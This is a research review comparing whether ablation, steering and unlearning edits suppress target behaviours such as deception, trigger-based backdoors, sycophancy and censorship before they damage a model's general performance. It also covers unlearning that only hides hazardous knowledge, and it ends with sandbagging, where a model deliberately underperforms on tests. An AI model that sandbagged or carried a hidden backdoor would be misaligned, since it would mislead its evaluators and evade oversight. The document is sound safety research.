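Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tested whether a behaviour would return after repeated removal. The model was DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters. Deception meant giving a false answer when the prompt asked for one, which is closer to following an instruction than to misleading anyone. GPT-4 supplied 1,000 truthful statements and 1,000 deceptive ones. Kapelko trained sparse autoencoders on the MLP activations that these produced in layers 2 and 3, and scored each feature:

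deception score = highest activation on deceptive text / (average activation on truthful text + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

In each cycle, Kapelko removed up to 50 of the highest-scoring features, with the exact number depending on a preset limit on the rise in perplexity. He then trained the model for five epochs (passes through the data) on deceptive statements alone, measured the deception score and perplexity again, and started the next cycle with a new search for features. In an earlier version, which kept blocking the features found in the first cycle, perplexity reached 120 after one round of retraining, apparently because the training had changed what those features represented.

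The deception score fell sharply after every ablation, but returned to its original level within a few epochs of retraining and often went higher. The score showed no lasting decline over ten cycles, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose 36%, from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concluded that deception is distributed across the network and closely tied to its core abilities.

Kapelko's experiment does not establish that the deceptive behaviour survived the edit, because a model trained on a thousand deceptive statements will probably learn to produce them whether or not any trace of the old behaviour remains. A better test is whether it learns faster than a model that never had the behaviour. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* describes such a comparison. Two models learned to match the outputs of a third that lacked an unwanted capability. The one that started from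 existing weights relearned the capability quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it much more slowly. Kapelko made no such comparison, so the model might have recovered the old behaviour or learned it anew.

The rise in perplexity is also hard to attribute to the ablations, because most of it occurred during retraining. Fifty epochs of training on a narrow set of false statements could easily make a small model worse at predicting Wikipedia, even without ablation. To separate the two causes, Kapelko would have needed one run with the same retraining and no ablation, and another with random features ablated. The paper reports neither, and lists the missing random-feature control among its limitations.

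The deception score is a weak measure. It compares a maximum with an average, so a feature that fires rarely but strongly on both kinds of text can score highly. It also measures activations, and Kapelko set the activations of removed features to zero when calculating it, so some of the drop after each ablation was built into the measure. The paper does not report how often the model produced false answers.

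If anything, Kapelko's study suggests that suppression came before excessive damage. The deception score dropped sharply while each ablation stayed within the perplexity limit, which served as the tolerance for damage. Kapelko did not set a level at which deception would count as removed, so the suppression threshold is unknown, but nothing in the results shows that damage came first. The study does show that a behaviour can return after more training even if the model passes a test immediately after the edit. It also shows that limiting the damage from each ablation does not cap the total, since the limit did not apply to the retraining and each cycle started from an already damaged model.

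### Hidden knowledge

Unlearning, which means training a model to lose specified knowledge, provides the clearest evidence that something can stop showing up in tests but remain in the model. Unlearning changes many weights and has no single strength setting, but researchers face the same problem of deciding when the target is gone.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic Fellows programme, 2026) examines public models that had undergone unlearning to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The usual test is WMDP-cyber, which has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. 凤凰网 reports that some of the 23 models scored close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the answer letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first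 on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

The answers stayed hidden in two main ways. In some models, cybersecurity text acted like a backdoor trigger and disrupted the model's internal computation. The methods that looked most successful on the standard test worked this way. In other models, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers before later layers suppressed it. Training had increased the activity of neurons that respond to all text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50.

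Models from two unlearning methods ranked the right answer above three others on 32% to 47% of questions. When the researchers cancelled one shared shift in the models' activations, that share rose to between 72% and 84%. Guesswork cannot easily explain this rise, even though ranking an answer is easier than producing it unprompted and a model might sometimes favour the right text merely because it sounds plausible. The knowledge must largely have been there already. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide knowledge.

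A behaviour can survive unlearning because the training objective is usually to make certain answers less likely. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) gives the example of a model that should forget that Paris is the capital of France. Training could make "Paris" less likely by removing that fact, but also by damaging the model's grasp of the word "capital" or of the sentence's grammar. That damage lowers the test score but leaves the fact in place and harms performance on unrelated text, so it raises the true suppression threshold and lowers the damage threshold. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) suggests that removal may also be incomplete because most methods overlook the embedding layer, which turns each token into the first vector the model processes.

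Retraining can test for hidden knowledge if the test facts differ from those used in retraining. 凤凰网 describes a 2024 experiment by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, who retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then asked about others that nobody could infer from the first set. Accuracy on the second set returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. New learning cannot explain this recovery, whereas it could in Kapelko's experiment, because the retraining data did not contain the answers. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* likewise found that no technique came close to halving accuracy on held-out facts after retraining, and judged the techniques much closer to refusal training than to removal.

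Rewording a question can sometimes bring back a behaviour that an edit seemed to remove. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which models passed standard tests of forgetting but still revealed the supposedly forgotten facts when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. The researchers recovered these facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). That figure is a maximum, so the typical rate may be much lower. Even so, a suppression threshold measured with one style of question may be far too low for another.

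Removal is easier when training has put the knowledge in one place. Anthropic trained a model that routed each of four specialised subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, to its own module. Deleting a module removed the capability about as well as never training on the subject, without degrading general performance. Restoring the knowledge with a small amount of retraining was also about as hard as teaching it to a model that had never been trained on the data. Developers have to choose this design before training, so it does not help with a model whose knowledge is already spread across its weights.

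## Experiments in which damage came first

Testing an edit at a single strength can be enough to show that damage came first. If the edit harms normal performance beyond the tolerance without suppressing the target behaviour, the damage threshold is lower than the suppression threshold, unless a weaker edit suppressed the behaviour better. If the weakest edit tested crosses both thresholds, the order is unknown.

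The refusal edit that made Gemma-2-9B collapse passes this test for almost any level and tolerance. The attempts to remove emotions from stories also pass it, if rewriting more than half of a model's unrelated answers counts as damage. Many other experiments found damage alongside suppression, which is weaker evidence that damage came first.

### Backdoors that outlast the damage

*Why Attack Success Rate Gives a False Picture of Backdoor Removal* reports the clearest sweep, which concerns a backdoor. The researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B to give a fixed refusal whenever a prompt contained the words "Current Year: 2024". To find the attention heads involved, the researcher averaged each head's output over prompts with the trigger, inserted that average while the model processed an ordinary prompt, and measured how much more likely the refusal became. The researcher then set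 the highest-ranking heads to zero.

The test used 256 new prompts with the trigger and as many without it. With the trigger, the models gave the exact refusal at these rates:

| Heads removed | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 99.6% |
| 8 | 82.8% | 98.8% |
| 16 | 84.8% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 74.2% | 65.2% |

Qwen's answers to ordinary prompts got worse once the researcher had removed two heads, when the backdoor still worked 99% of the time. The model made more mistakes and began to refuse harmless requests. Its ordinary answers kept getting worse as the researcher removed more heads, yet with 32 removed, the trigger still produced the refusal in 74% of cases. Damage therefore came first if the backdoor counts as removed only at some success rate below 74%, and if the loss of normal performance at 32 heads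 exceeds what is acceptable. The researcher did not set an acceptable loss, so two heads marks only the first visible decline.

Llama's apparent improvement at 32 heads was mostly a change of wording. In 58 of the 256 answers, the model replaced "I am sorry" with a variation of "We are sorry". A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and it still put about 99% in the refused group. Llama's ordinary answers also began to get worse at 32 heads. Damage came first here too, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from the last strength tested.

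The judge seems reliable enough. The researcher labelled 280 answers by hand, re-examined the 24 disagreements, and put the judge's accuracy at 95.4%. The post reports no comparison with randomly chosen heads, which is a more serious weakness because some of the damage may come from losing any heads. The rates also vary between runs. *Backdoor Attribution*, the study whose method the researcher was repeating, found the refusal in 90.6% of Qwen's answers with 32 heads removed.

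The ranking may partly explain the poor suppression. Inserting a head's output shows whether that head can cause the refusal, but removing the head suppresses the refusal only if the model depends on it. Other heads may do the same job, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. Setting a head's output to zero may also move it far from its usual value, so the researcher suggests using each head's average output instead, which might raise the damage threshold.

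A second edit added up the average outputs of the top heads on prompts with the trigger, and subtracted the resulting vector at one layer. Judged by the exact refusal, it removed 95% of the backdoor's effect in Llama and 75% in Qwen. The researcher then calculated how much of the model's normal usefulness was still missing when the trigger was present:

share still missing = 1 − (good answers after the edit / good answers expected)

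The relative reduction was 54% for Llama (1 − 30.5/65.6) and 72% for Qwen (1 − 20.7/73.8). Judging layers by the exact phrase was badly misleading for Llama, because at layer 20, which looked best by that measure, a single reworded refusal made up 69.5% of the answers. Subtracting the vector at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers as at layer 20. The researcher varied the layer but not the strength, and reports these results only for prompts with the trigger, so they show that suppression was incomplete but not which threshold came first.

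### Looking for a push that works without the trigger

In practice, someone who downloads a backdoored model doesn't know the trigger. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters with additive steering. They built one direction from six questions that Anthropic had used for probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) to catch backdoored models. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones, so any effect it had probably came from disturbing the model in general.

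A direction built from the trigger did better. Kim and colleagues also used the trigger to estimate their backdoor direction, which an ordinary user could not do.

Harabor and colleagues found no single push that switched off the backdoor across a model family without breaking the model. Damage therefore came before suppression when the models had to share a setting, which is a stricter requirement than finding a setting for each model. For example, if the usable strengths ran from 1 to 2 in one model and from 3 to 4 in another, both backdoors could be removed, but no single strength would work for both models.

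The stricter requirement is still sensible, because finding the usable range for a particular model means measuring how often the backdoor fires, which requires the trigger. A user without the trigger has to choose a strength that worked on similar models and hope it works on this one. The user can still measure the damage, though Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss harm to a model's written answers.

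The failure of the probe direction also fits a wider pattern in which part of a model reveals a behaviour but does not control it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines a backdoor that makes models continue a text in French. It ranks sparse autoencoder features by an estimate of how much each contributes to choosing French over English. In late layers, a feature can rank highly because it helps write the French words, even when changing it does not control the backdoor. Ablating such a feature might well damage the model's French while leaving the trigger working.

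### Less sycophancy and less agreement with the truth

Making a model less sycophantic may also make it stop agreeing with true statements. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested for this by giving Llama-3-8B both sides of each topic in separate conversations. For example, a user would say that cats are better than dogs in one conversation and that dogs are better than cats in another, or that the Earth is flat in one and round in another. Agreeing with both opinions about pets is sycophantic, but the model should agree that the Earth is round.

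The steering vector was the average activation before disagreeing answers minus the average before agreeing ones, taken at layer 8. Buchan added it at seven strengths from 0.25 to 4. The main points on the two curves were:

| Strength | Sycophantic agreement | Agreement with true statements |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 93% | 96% |
| 1 | 33% | 78% |
| 2 | 9% | 72% |

The starting rates come from Buchan's main experiment, and the other rates come from the sweep. Up to a strength of 2, at least 88% of the responses were valid, and they did not become systematically shorter. At a strength of 4, fewer than 68% were valid, which Buchan treats as the start of collapse.

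Which threshold came first depends on what counts as normal performance. If it means producing a valid response, suppression came first, because sycophancy fell to 9% before the output collapsed. If it means agreeing with true statements, the order depends on how much loss is tolerated. With a target of 10% sycophancy and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, damage came first, because at a strength of 1 the model had lost about 18 points of true agreement and was still sycophantic a third of the time. The loss at a strength of 2 would be just within a tolerance of 25 points.

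The size of that loss is uncertain. In the main experiment, it was 14% in one comparison and 20% in another at a strength of 2. In a separate comparison of prompts, agreement with true statements fell by only 3 points at a strength of 1 under the same casual wording. If the smaller figure is right, a tolerance of 10 points does not settle which came first, because both thresholds lie between 1 and 2. The true statements covered only six topics, so one unusual topic could change the average substantially.

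The sycophancy depended on an instruction to behave like a friend in casual conversation. When Buchan asked the question neutrally, the unsteered model agreed with the sycophantic statements only 5% of the time, so the edit had almost nothing to suppress. Steering at a strength of 1 still cut its agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%. A developer who left this edit on all the time would therefore damage performance in conversations where sycophancy wasn't a problem.

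A random-direction control gives some evidence that the vector's effect was selective. The real vector reduced sycophantic agreement by 74.6 points more than it reduced true agreement, while with a random vector the difference was 7.3 points. The control covered only some of the statements. It also measures only the difference between the two falls, so we don't know how much a random vector would have reduced agreement with true statements.

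Buchan found signs that a more targeted edit could do less damage. Activations before sycophantic agreement and before true agreement lay in largely different subspaces, but the steering vector had almost equal components in both. He proposes two explanations for why sycophancy still fell much further than true agreement. Some attention heads may separate the two kinds of agreement more cleanly than the residual stream does, or the difference may emerge only as the model generates its answer. Steering individual heads should avoid the damage if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

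The effect was at least predictable. For each topic, Buchan took the lower of the model's two agreement rates, so a topic scored highly only if the model agreed with both sides. This score correlated with the size of the steering effect at 0.88 on the original 25 topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. A developer could use it to predict which topics an edit will affect most. The edit transferred poorly to Mistral-7B, where a strength of 2 reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too small a drop for a useful test of what else the edit changed.

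### When the lost skill is part of the behaviour

The loss recorded in some experiments may not be damage. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the projection that prevented broad misalignment also stopped Qwen2.5-14B from learning the narrow behaviour in its fine-tuning data. That behaviour was giving reckless advice in one field, which few users would want.

The measure of the lost skill was not independent either, because the researcher scored the broad and narrow behaviours on the same alignment scale. Any edit that made every answer more aligned therefore had to lower the narrow score. The coherence of the answers rose from 85.9 to 96.3 out of 100. The researcher did not test the projected model's general capability, so the loss of a useful skill may have gone unnoticed, but nothing here shows that one was lost. Because only full projection was tested,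 the experiment shows that two closely related behaviours disappeared together, but not which would disappear first.

Deleting the same directions from a model that had already been fine-tuned had a much smaller effect, removing 36% of the misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%), while deleting random directions removed none. The 36% reduction would lower the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to about 18%. The study does not report how this edit affected normal performance, so we cannot compare the incomplete suppression with any damage.

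Another of the study's interventions came closer to damaging normal performance first. The researcher identified a group of directions shared by the weight changes that had made three published models misaligned, then stopped a new fine-tuning run from changing the weights along those directions. The proportion of answers judged misaligned fell only slightly, from 22.6% to 20.9%. But the model became much worse at portraying a capable bad character on request, a skill that a novelist might want. Its preference for answers that fitted the character, which the researcher used to measure this skill, fell from 9.31 to 3.50. When the researcher instead constrained a random group of directions of the same size, the preference was 9.56.

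At the one strength tested, the model had lost more than 60% of its preference for in-character answers, while most of the misalignment remained. For any strict suppression target, damage therefore came first. The constraint limits what a model can learn, so this result may be a poor guide to edits of a finished model. The suppression itself may not be real. A more sensitive measure based on answer probabilities found a larger effect than the random constraint had, but at the level of prompt groups the effect just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.052).

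The study also tested the reverse edit, adding the misaligned direction to a model that had never learned to misbehave. In the main experiment, the share of misaligned answers rose to 45.4% while at least 98% of responses stayed coherent, and only stronger doses made the responses incoherent. In another test, responses lost coherence near a dose of 0.1, before broad misalignment appeared. The two results are hard to reconcile, and the doses may not be on the same scale. Neither result shows how much damage removing the direction would do.

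### Adding styles and traits

Experiments that add a behaviour give the most dramatic figures for damage. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Given a description such as "be funny", the tool generates contrasting examples, finds sparse autoencoder features that distinguish them, and chooses a value for each feature. Sprejer and colleagues used it to add 14 styles to two Llama models, which then had to reason their way through 171 MMLU questions. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scored style and coherence on scales with a maximum of 5:

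| Model and condition | Style | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8B, unedited | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| 8B, asked for the style | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| 8B, steered | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| 70B, unedited | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| 70B, asked for the style | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| 70B, steered | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |

The tool chose one setting for each style, so there is no curve showing how style and accuracy changed with steering strength. Whether damage came first depends on the style score that counts as success. If the target were an average of 4, damage would have come first, because both steered models lost more than 12 points of accuracy without reaching it. If the target were 3.2, the order would be unknown, because both models had already reached the target and lost more than 12 points at the chosen settings. The averages also cover large differences between answers and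 between styles. Most answers showed the requested style either fully or not at all. The 8B model showed the humorous and emotional styles strongly, but its accuracy fell to about a third. With the "concise" style, its accuracy was still 60.8%.

Some of the lost accuracy is a formatting failure, because Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model left out the tag that marked its choice. They report that missing tags usually came with incoherent text, so this is still damage, but not necessarily lost knowledge. They didn't include a random-direction control, or a weaker setting to show whether the model could produce the same style with less damage.

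At least some of the damage was avoidable. When the researchers steered the 8B model and also asked it for the style, the style score was 3.86 and accuracy was 52.9%, both higher than with steering alone. The benefit was less clear in the 70B model, where accuracy rose to 79.0% but the style score fell to 3.33.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing habits and impressions of famous people. They added a difference-in-means vector at layer 15, with coefficients from 1 to 20. For most behaviours, the trait grew stronger at low coefficients, peaked, and then faded. Coherence and relevance fell across the whole range and were close to zero at the largest coefficients.

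Damage began before the trait reached its peak, though a reasonable tolerance for damage might still allow a steering strength near that peak. With impressions of famous people, the answers deteriorated early, and steering achieved an average trait score of only 51.4 out of 100, compared with 89.1 when the researchers asked the model for the impression. Someone who needed a score of 80 would probably have damaged the answers before reaching it. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and asking scored 87.9.

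The study's main figures for damage are an average coherence of 49 with steering and about 88 with prompting. The steering figure averages over all trials, and if these covered the whole range of coefficients, it doesn't show how coherent the model is at the strengths someone would choose. A model with a coherence of 90 at half of the strengths and 8 at the other half would also average 49, even though half of the strengths would be usable. The study also has no random-direction control.

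One of its results suggests that damage starts at a lower steering strength when the direction is poorly estimated. Bas and Novak built steering vectors for a vegan persona from different numbers of examples. Vectors built from few examples gave their best results at low coefficients. With more examples, the trait kept growing at higher coefficients and the text quality held up for longer, even though the difference between the two averages was smaller. This is probably because averaging over more examples removes accidental differences between the two sets that disturb the model without strengthening the trait.

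## Experiments in which the behaviour went first

Showing that an edit removed the behaviour before it damaged normal performance is harder than showing the reverse, because every performance measure that matters has to stay within its tolerance at a strength that removes the behaviour. An edit may therefore seem to do little damage only because nobody measured what it damaged most.

### Asking a question instead of answering

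The derailed answers in *From Behavior to Mechanism* were clarifying questions, not broken text. Llama-3.3-70B received 100 everyday requests with a slightly unkind or unsuitable premise and replied to 42 of them with a clarifying question. Ablating one direction cut these questions by more than half on one set of 50 requests, where 14 requests stopped getting one and 2 started. It cut them by more than three quarters on the other set, where 18 requests stopped getting one and none started.

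Ablating a random direction changed the text of 42 answers in the first set and 44 in the second, but the number of questions barely changed. The random edit did disturb the model, so it is a more convincing control than it first appears.

The researcher also tried additive steering at one layer, on the first set. Pushing away from the direction at strengths of 3, 6 and 12 reduced the share of questions from 40% to 16%, 4% and 0%. If 5% counts as removal, the behaviour was removed at a strength between 3 and 6. The answers remained fluent and on task even at 12, which is about the length of a typical activation at that layer.

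This target may be easy to suppress because, as with refusal, the first few words largely determine what kind of reply follows. The researcher estimated the direction from the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins.

The main text reports no capability benchmark, and one would probably miss the most likely loss, which is the ability to ask a question when a request really is unclear. A classifier trained on the activations of a separate 1-billion-parameter model predicted which requests the large model would answer with a question, with a balanced accuracy of 72% (chance is 50%). The small model had not written any of the replies, so the requests that drew questions must themselves differ from the others, and the researcher attributes this difference to ambiguity. The ablated direction may therefore partly represent ambiguity, and removing it might make the model guess when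 it should ask.

### One matrix for sycophancy

A more ambitious claim comes from Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper. Any weight matrix can be split into a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each part of an MLP matrix reads one direction, v, from the input and writes one direction, u, to the output, with strength σ. Noël found that in ten of eleven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the dominant part of a single MLP matrix controlled sycophancy. Shrinking that part reduced how often the model sided with a mistaken user when it had to choose between answers. Noël's companion paper, *Belief Without Justification*, reports falls of 31 to 77 percentage points, and enlarging the same part raised sycophancy by 18 points on neutral inputs.

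The edit comes with a predicted safe strength:

|α| ≪ 1/SNR

SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio for the layer, calculated from the weights alone. If the SNR were 5, the strength α would have to be well below 0.2. A rule of this form makes sense because shrinking part of the matrix by a tenth changes the output more when that part is dominant.

This rule comes close to predicting a damage threshold before anyone runs the edited model. But "well below 0.2" could mean 0.1 or 0.02, and the difference may affect whether the behaviour is gone. The rule also gives no suppression threshold, so researchers still have to measure how much sycophancy remains within the safe range.

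On Gemma-4-E2B-it, the edit both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning. This one result shows that an alignment tax is not inevitable, but not how often developers can avoid it. Stronger compression did reduce capability, though not in proportion to its strength. The edit failed on Mistral-7B-v0.3, as Noël had predicted from the weights, because compliance was spread across many parts of the matrix.

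A model that becomes less sycophantic on forced choices could also be disagreeing more with everyone, as Buchan found with his steering vector. Noël's edit needs the same test on true statements, and reasoning scores cannot replace it.

Other researchers have found sycophancy in different components. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues found in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* that steering worked best in a few middle-layer attention heads. Both accounts could be right if heads carry the user's opinion forward and an MLP turns it into agreement.

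Narrow edits are meant to put fewer other skills at risk. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) reports that fine-tuning all of a model's weights to reduce sycophancy lowered its general ability, and proposes tuning only the relevant components. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) narrows the fine-tuning further, to about 3% of the MLP neurons in two Gemma-2 models. Even a small set of components can have other uses, though. Some of the sycophancy heads in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* also gathered information from the rest of the user's message.

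A narrow edit can also fail to remove the behaviour. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), researchers found a few directions for each of several kinds of sycophancy. Adding eight directions to a neutral model reproduced 98% of the shift in behaviour for one kind and 86% for another, but removing the directions from a sycophantic model changed its behaviour by less than 7%. They attribute this to redundancy. Such an edit could have no usable range even if it did no damage, because the behaviour would remain.

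### Correcting only some tokens

Another way to protect ordinary text is to leave most of it unsteered. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama-3.3-70B to conceal a mistake it had made, or to be dismissive towards people in distress. They then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering, and compared three rules that used the same direction.

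Let ρ be an activation's component along the direction, and let m be the boundary that a simple classifier draws between good and bad behaviour. The rules are:

- **Fixed push:** add the same vector to every token.
- **Target rule:** if ρ is below m, move it to a fixed target t on the good side.
- **Mirror rule:** if ρ is below m, raise it by 2a(m − ρ), where a is the strength.

With a = 1, the mirror rule reflects the activation to the same distance on the other side of the boundary. Herbster and colleagues used a = 4 for honesty and 3 for compassion. At their chosen settings, the results were:

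| Rule | Honesty (0–100) | MMLU | Compassion (0–100) | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Fixed push | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Target rule | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Mirror rule | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

With instructions to behave well, and no steering, the model scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion.

Honesty steering with the target rule lowered the MMLU score by 16 points, although the rule was supposed to leave harmless text unchanged. Suppose the boundary is at 0, the target is at 10, and the mirror rule has a strength of 4. The target rule moves a token at −0.1, barely on the wrong side, by 10.1, while the mirror rule moves it by 0.8. For a token at −2, the target rule's move is 12 and the mirror rule's is 16. The target rule therefore makes a large change to every token below the boundary, while the mirror rule makes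 large changes to clearly dishonest tokens and very small ones to tokens near the boundary.

In Llama, activations for ordinary text such as MMLU questions lay around or below the honesty boundary. The target rule therefore moved many of them to a distant target, even though the text was not dishonest. In Qwen3.6-27B, the same rule lowered the MMLU score by only about 0.6 points under honesty steering, which supports the view that the damage depended on where Llama's boundary lay.

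The mirror rule also recovered only 38 of the 69 honesty points lost to the bad instructions, compared with 53 for the target rule, so some of its advantage may come from doing less. With a tolerance of 5 MMLU points, it has a usable setting if success means an honesty score of 60, but the chosen setting falls short if success means a score of 75.

MASK, a separate test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, gives a fairer comparison. At the same settings, the fixed push raised the share of honest answers from 53.6% to 77.1%, and the mirror rule raised it to 75.5%. Despite these similar gains, the fixed push lowered MMLU scores by about 13 points, compared with about 3 for the mirror rule.

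Herbster and colleagues then tested abusive language, which they had not used to develop the rules. The fixed push raised the non-toxicity score on Llama from 19.6 to 85.0, and the mirror rule raised it to 79.0. At that strength, a judge preferred the fixed-push answers to the unsteered model's on ordinary instructions only 6% of the time. With the mirror rule, the figure stayed between 49% and 53% at every strength, where 50% means no difference. The researchers measured toxicity and answer quality at slightly different layers, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

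Herbster and colleagues chose each setting to restore as much of the trait as possible while keeping coherence at 90% or more of its usual level. The target rule met that condition but still lowered the MMLU score by 16 points. MMLU therefore detected a loss that the coherence score missed, although it had missed large changes in *Centered Ablation*. Testing only single replies can also miss damage. Over a ten-turn conversation with the fixed push towards compassion, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18%.

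### Editing while the model trains

Researchers can prevent a behaviour from developing by editing a model during fine-tuning, and can then remove the edit. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) applied this to models that became broadly misaligned after learning to write insecure code.

The researchers first fine-tuned a model normally and compared its activations with those of the original. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the differences varied most. They then read the texts that scored highest and lowest on each direction and picked the directions that seemed to represent misaligned concepts, such as crime or violence. Next, they fine-tuned the original model while ablating those directions. The ablation also blocked the training signal along them, so the model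 had to learn the task in other ways. After training, the model ran without the ablation.

In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, misaligned answers became 18 times rarer in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 times rarer in Mistral-Small-24B, and both models could still write insecure code. The paper's conference abstract gives a tenfold reduction in misaligned answers with no loss of performance on the training task.

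To test whether ablation simply made the models learn less of everything, the researchers trained other models on fewer examples. At the same level of skill in insecure coding, the models trained with ablation were much less misaligned than these. Directions the researchers chose by reading examples also worked better than random or top-ranked ones.

The method worked on some tasks in which every training example contained a misleading cue. In one, a model had to choose the pronoun that fitted the grammar of a sentence and ignore stereotypes about who does which job. On tests that reversed the cue, accuracy rose from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. The method failed when the model had to separate a question about subject–verb agreement from one about pronouns, because the researchers could not find distinct directions for such similar ideas.

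The researchers measured damage to performance by the loss on the training task, writing insecure code, which is a poor measure of general ability. They also warn that the chosen directions may be "leaky", so a model could learn the unwanted concept in another form. If it did, the misalignment might appear only on questions the researchers had not asked.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes each of Anthropic's persona vectors as a difference in means for a character trait. Developers can subtract the vector while the finished model runs, to suppress a trait it has already learned. They can also do the opposite and add the vector during fine-tuning, so that the model does not need to shift in that direction to fit the data.

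An invented example shows why the second approach should do less damage. Suppose the training data would move activations by 3 units along the trait's direction. If the vector already supplies those 3 units during training, the weights don't have to change along that direction, and removing the vector afterwards leaves the model where it started. If developers instead train normally and subtract 3 units at run time, an input that had shifted by 3 returns to its original position, but an ordinary input that had shifted by only 1 ends up 2 units past its original position in the opposite direction. The training method avoids this overcorrection because it doesn't apply the vector once the model is in use.

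Concept ablation and added persona vectors have similar effects because both reduce the pressure on the weights to change along the unwanted direction. They could fail in different ways. If the added vector supplied 5 units along that direction when fitting the data required only 3, the model might learn a shift of −2, and removing the vector would leave it overcorrected.

### One edit in four models

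The same kind of edit may work well in one model and badly in another. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied models that avoid or distort topics censored in China. He estimated a direction from questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings, paired with similar questions about uncensored subjects, then ablated it. He reports that GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini afterwards gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers, while Qwen3-8B invented facts, for example replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor.

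The result for the first three models is better evidence that the edit did little damage than that it removed the behaviour. Human raters classified 32 of the models' answers from before the edit and 32 from after it. Accurate answers rose from 15 to 17, evasive ones fell from 6 to 4, and invented ones fell from 5 to 4. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. On a separate set of 48 prompts, the edit eliminated refusals in all three models, but each had refused only two to five times before it.

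In Qwen3-8B, only 1% of the 96 answers after ablation were accurate. Of the rest, 39% of the total described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, 14% lost the topic and 19% were garbled. Frank gives 72% for wrong events and dates combined, but that figure seems to include the answers that lost the topic. He concludes that the ablated direction carries factual knowledge as well as the tendency to censor.

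Excessive strength could also explain the errors. Frank used strengths from 2 to 20, although a strength of 1 removes the whole component. At 20, the component is reversed and nineteen times its original size. In the main test, most refusals persisted at 2 and had gone by 8. The breakdown of answers combines all the strengths, so we can't tell from it whether factual errors appeared before the refusals stopped. A follow-up found no refusals at a strength of 2 in most layers, but the unedited model didn't refuse the prompts used for the final check either.

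Ablating a different direction, linked to refusing harmful requests, caused no wrong events in Qwen3-8B, but 35% of answers were still refusals and 23% were evasions. This ablation therefore did less damage but also removed less of the behaviour.

Frank had tried to protect the model's abilities by removing the direction's overlap with activations for mathematics, coding, reasoning, writing and safety. The model lost historical knowledge, which was not among the protected abilities. Protecting it as well, and testing strengths between 0 and 2, would help to show whether the direction was poorly chosen or whether facts and censorship really share a direction.

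### When the behaviour is underperformance

Some models may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. An edit that stops this raises the model's score, so the score can mislead as the usual measure of damage.

Suppose a model could answer 80% of questions correctly but deliberately answers only 40% correctly. An edit stops the sandbagging but also reduces the model's ability to 60%. The model has lost a quarter of its ability, but its score rises by 20 points, so C(0) − C(s) is negative and the edit appears to do no damage. To detect this loss, researchers would need to compare the edited model with an estimate of its full ability before the edit, or measure damage on tasks where it does not sandbag.

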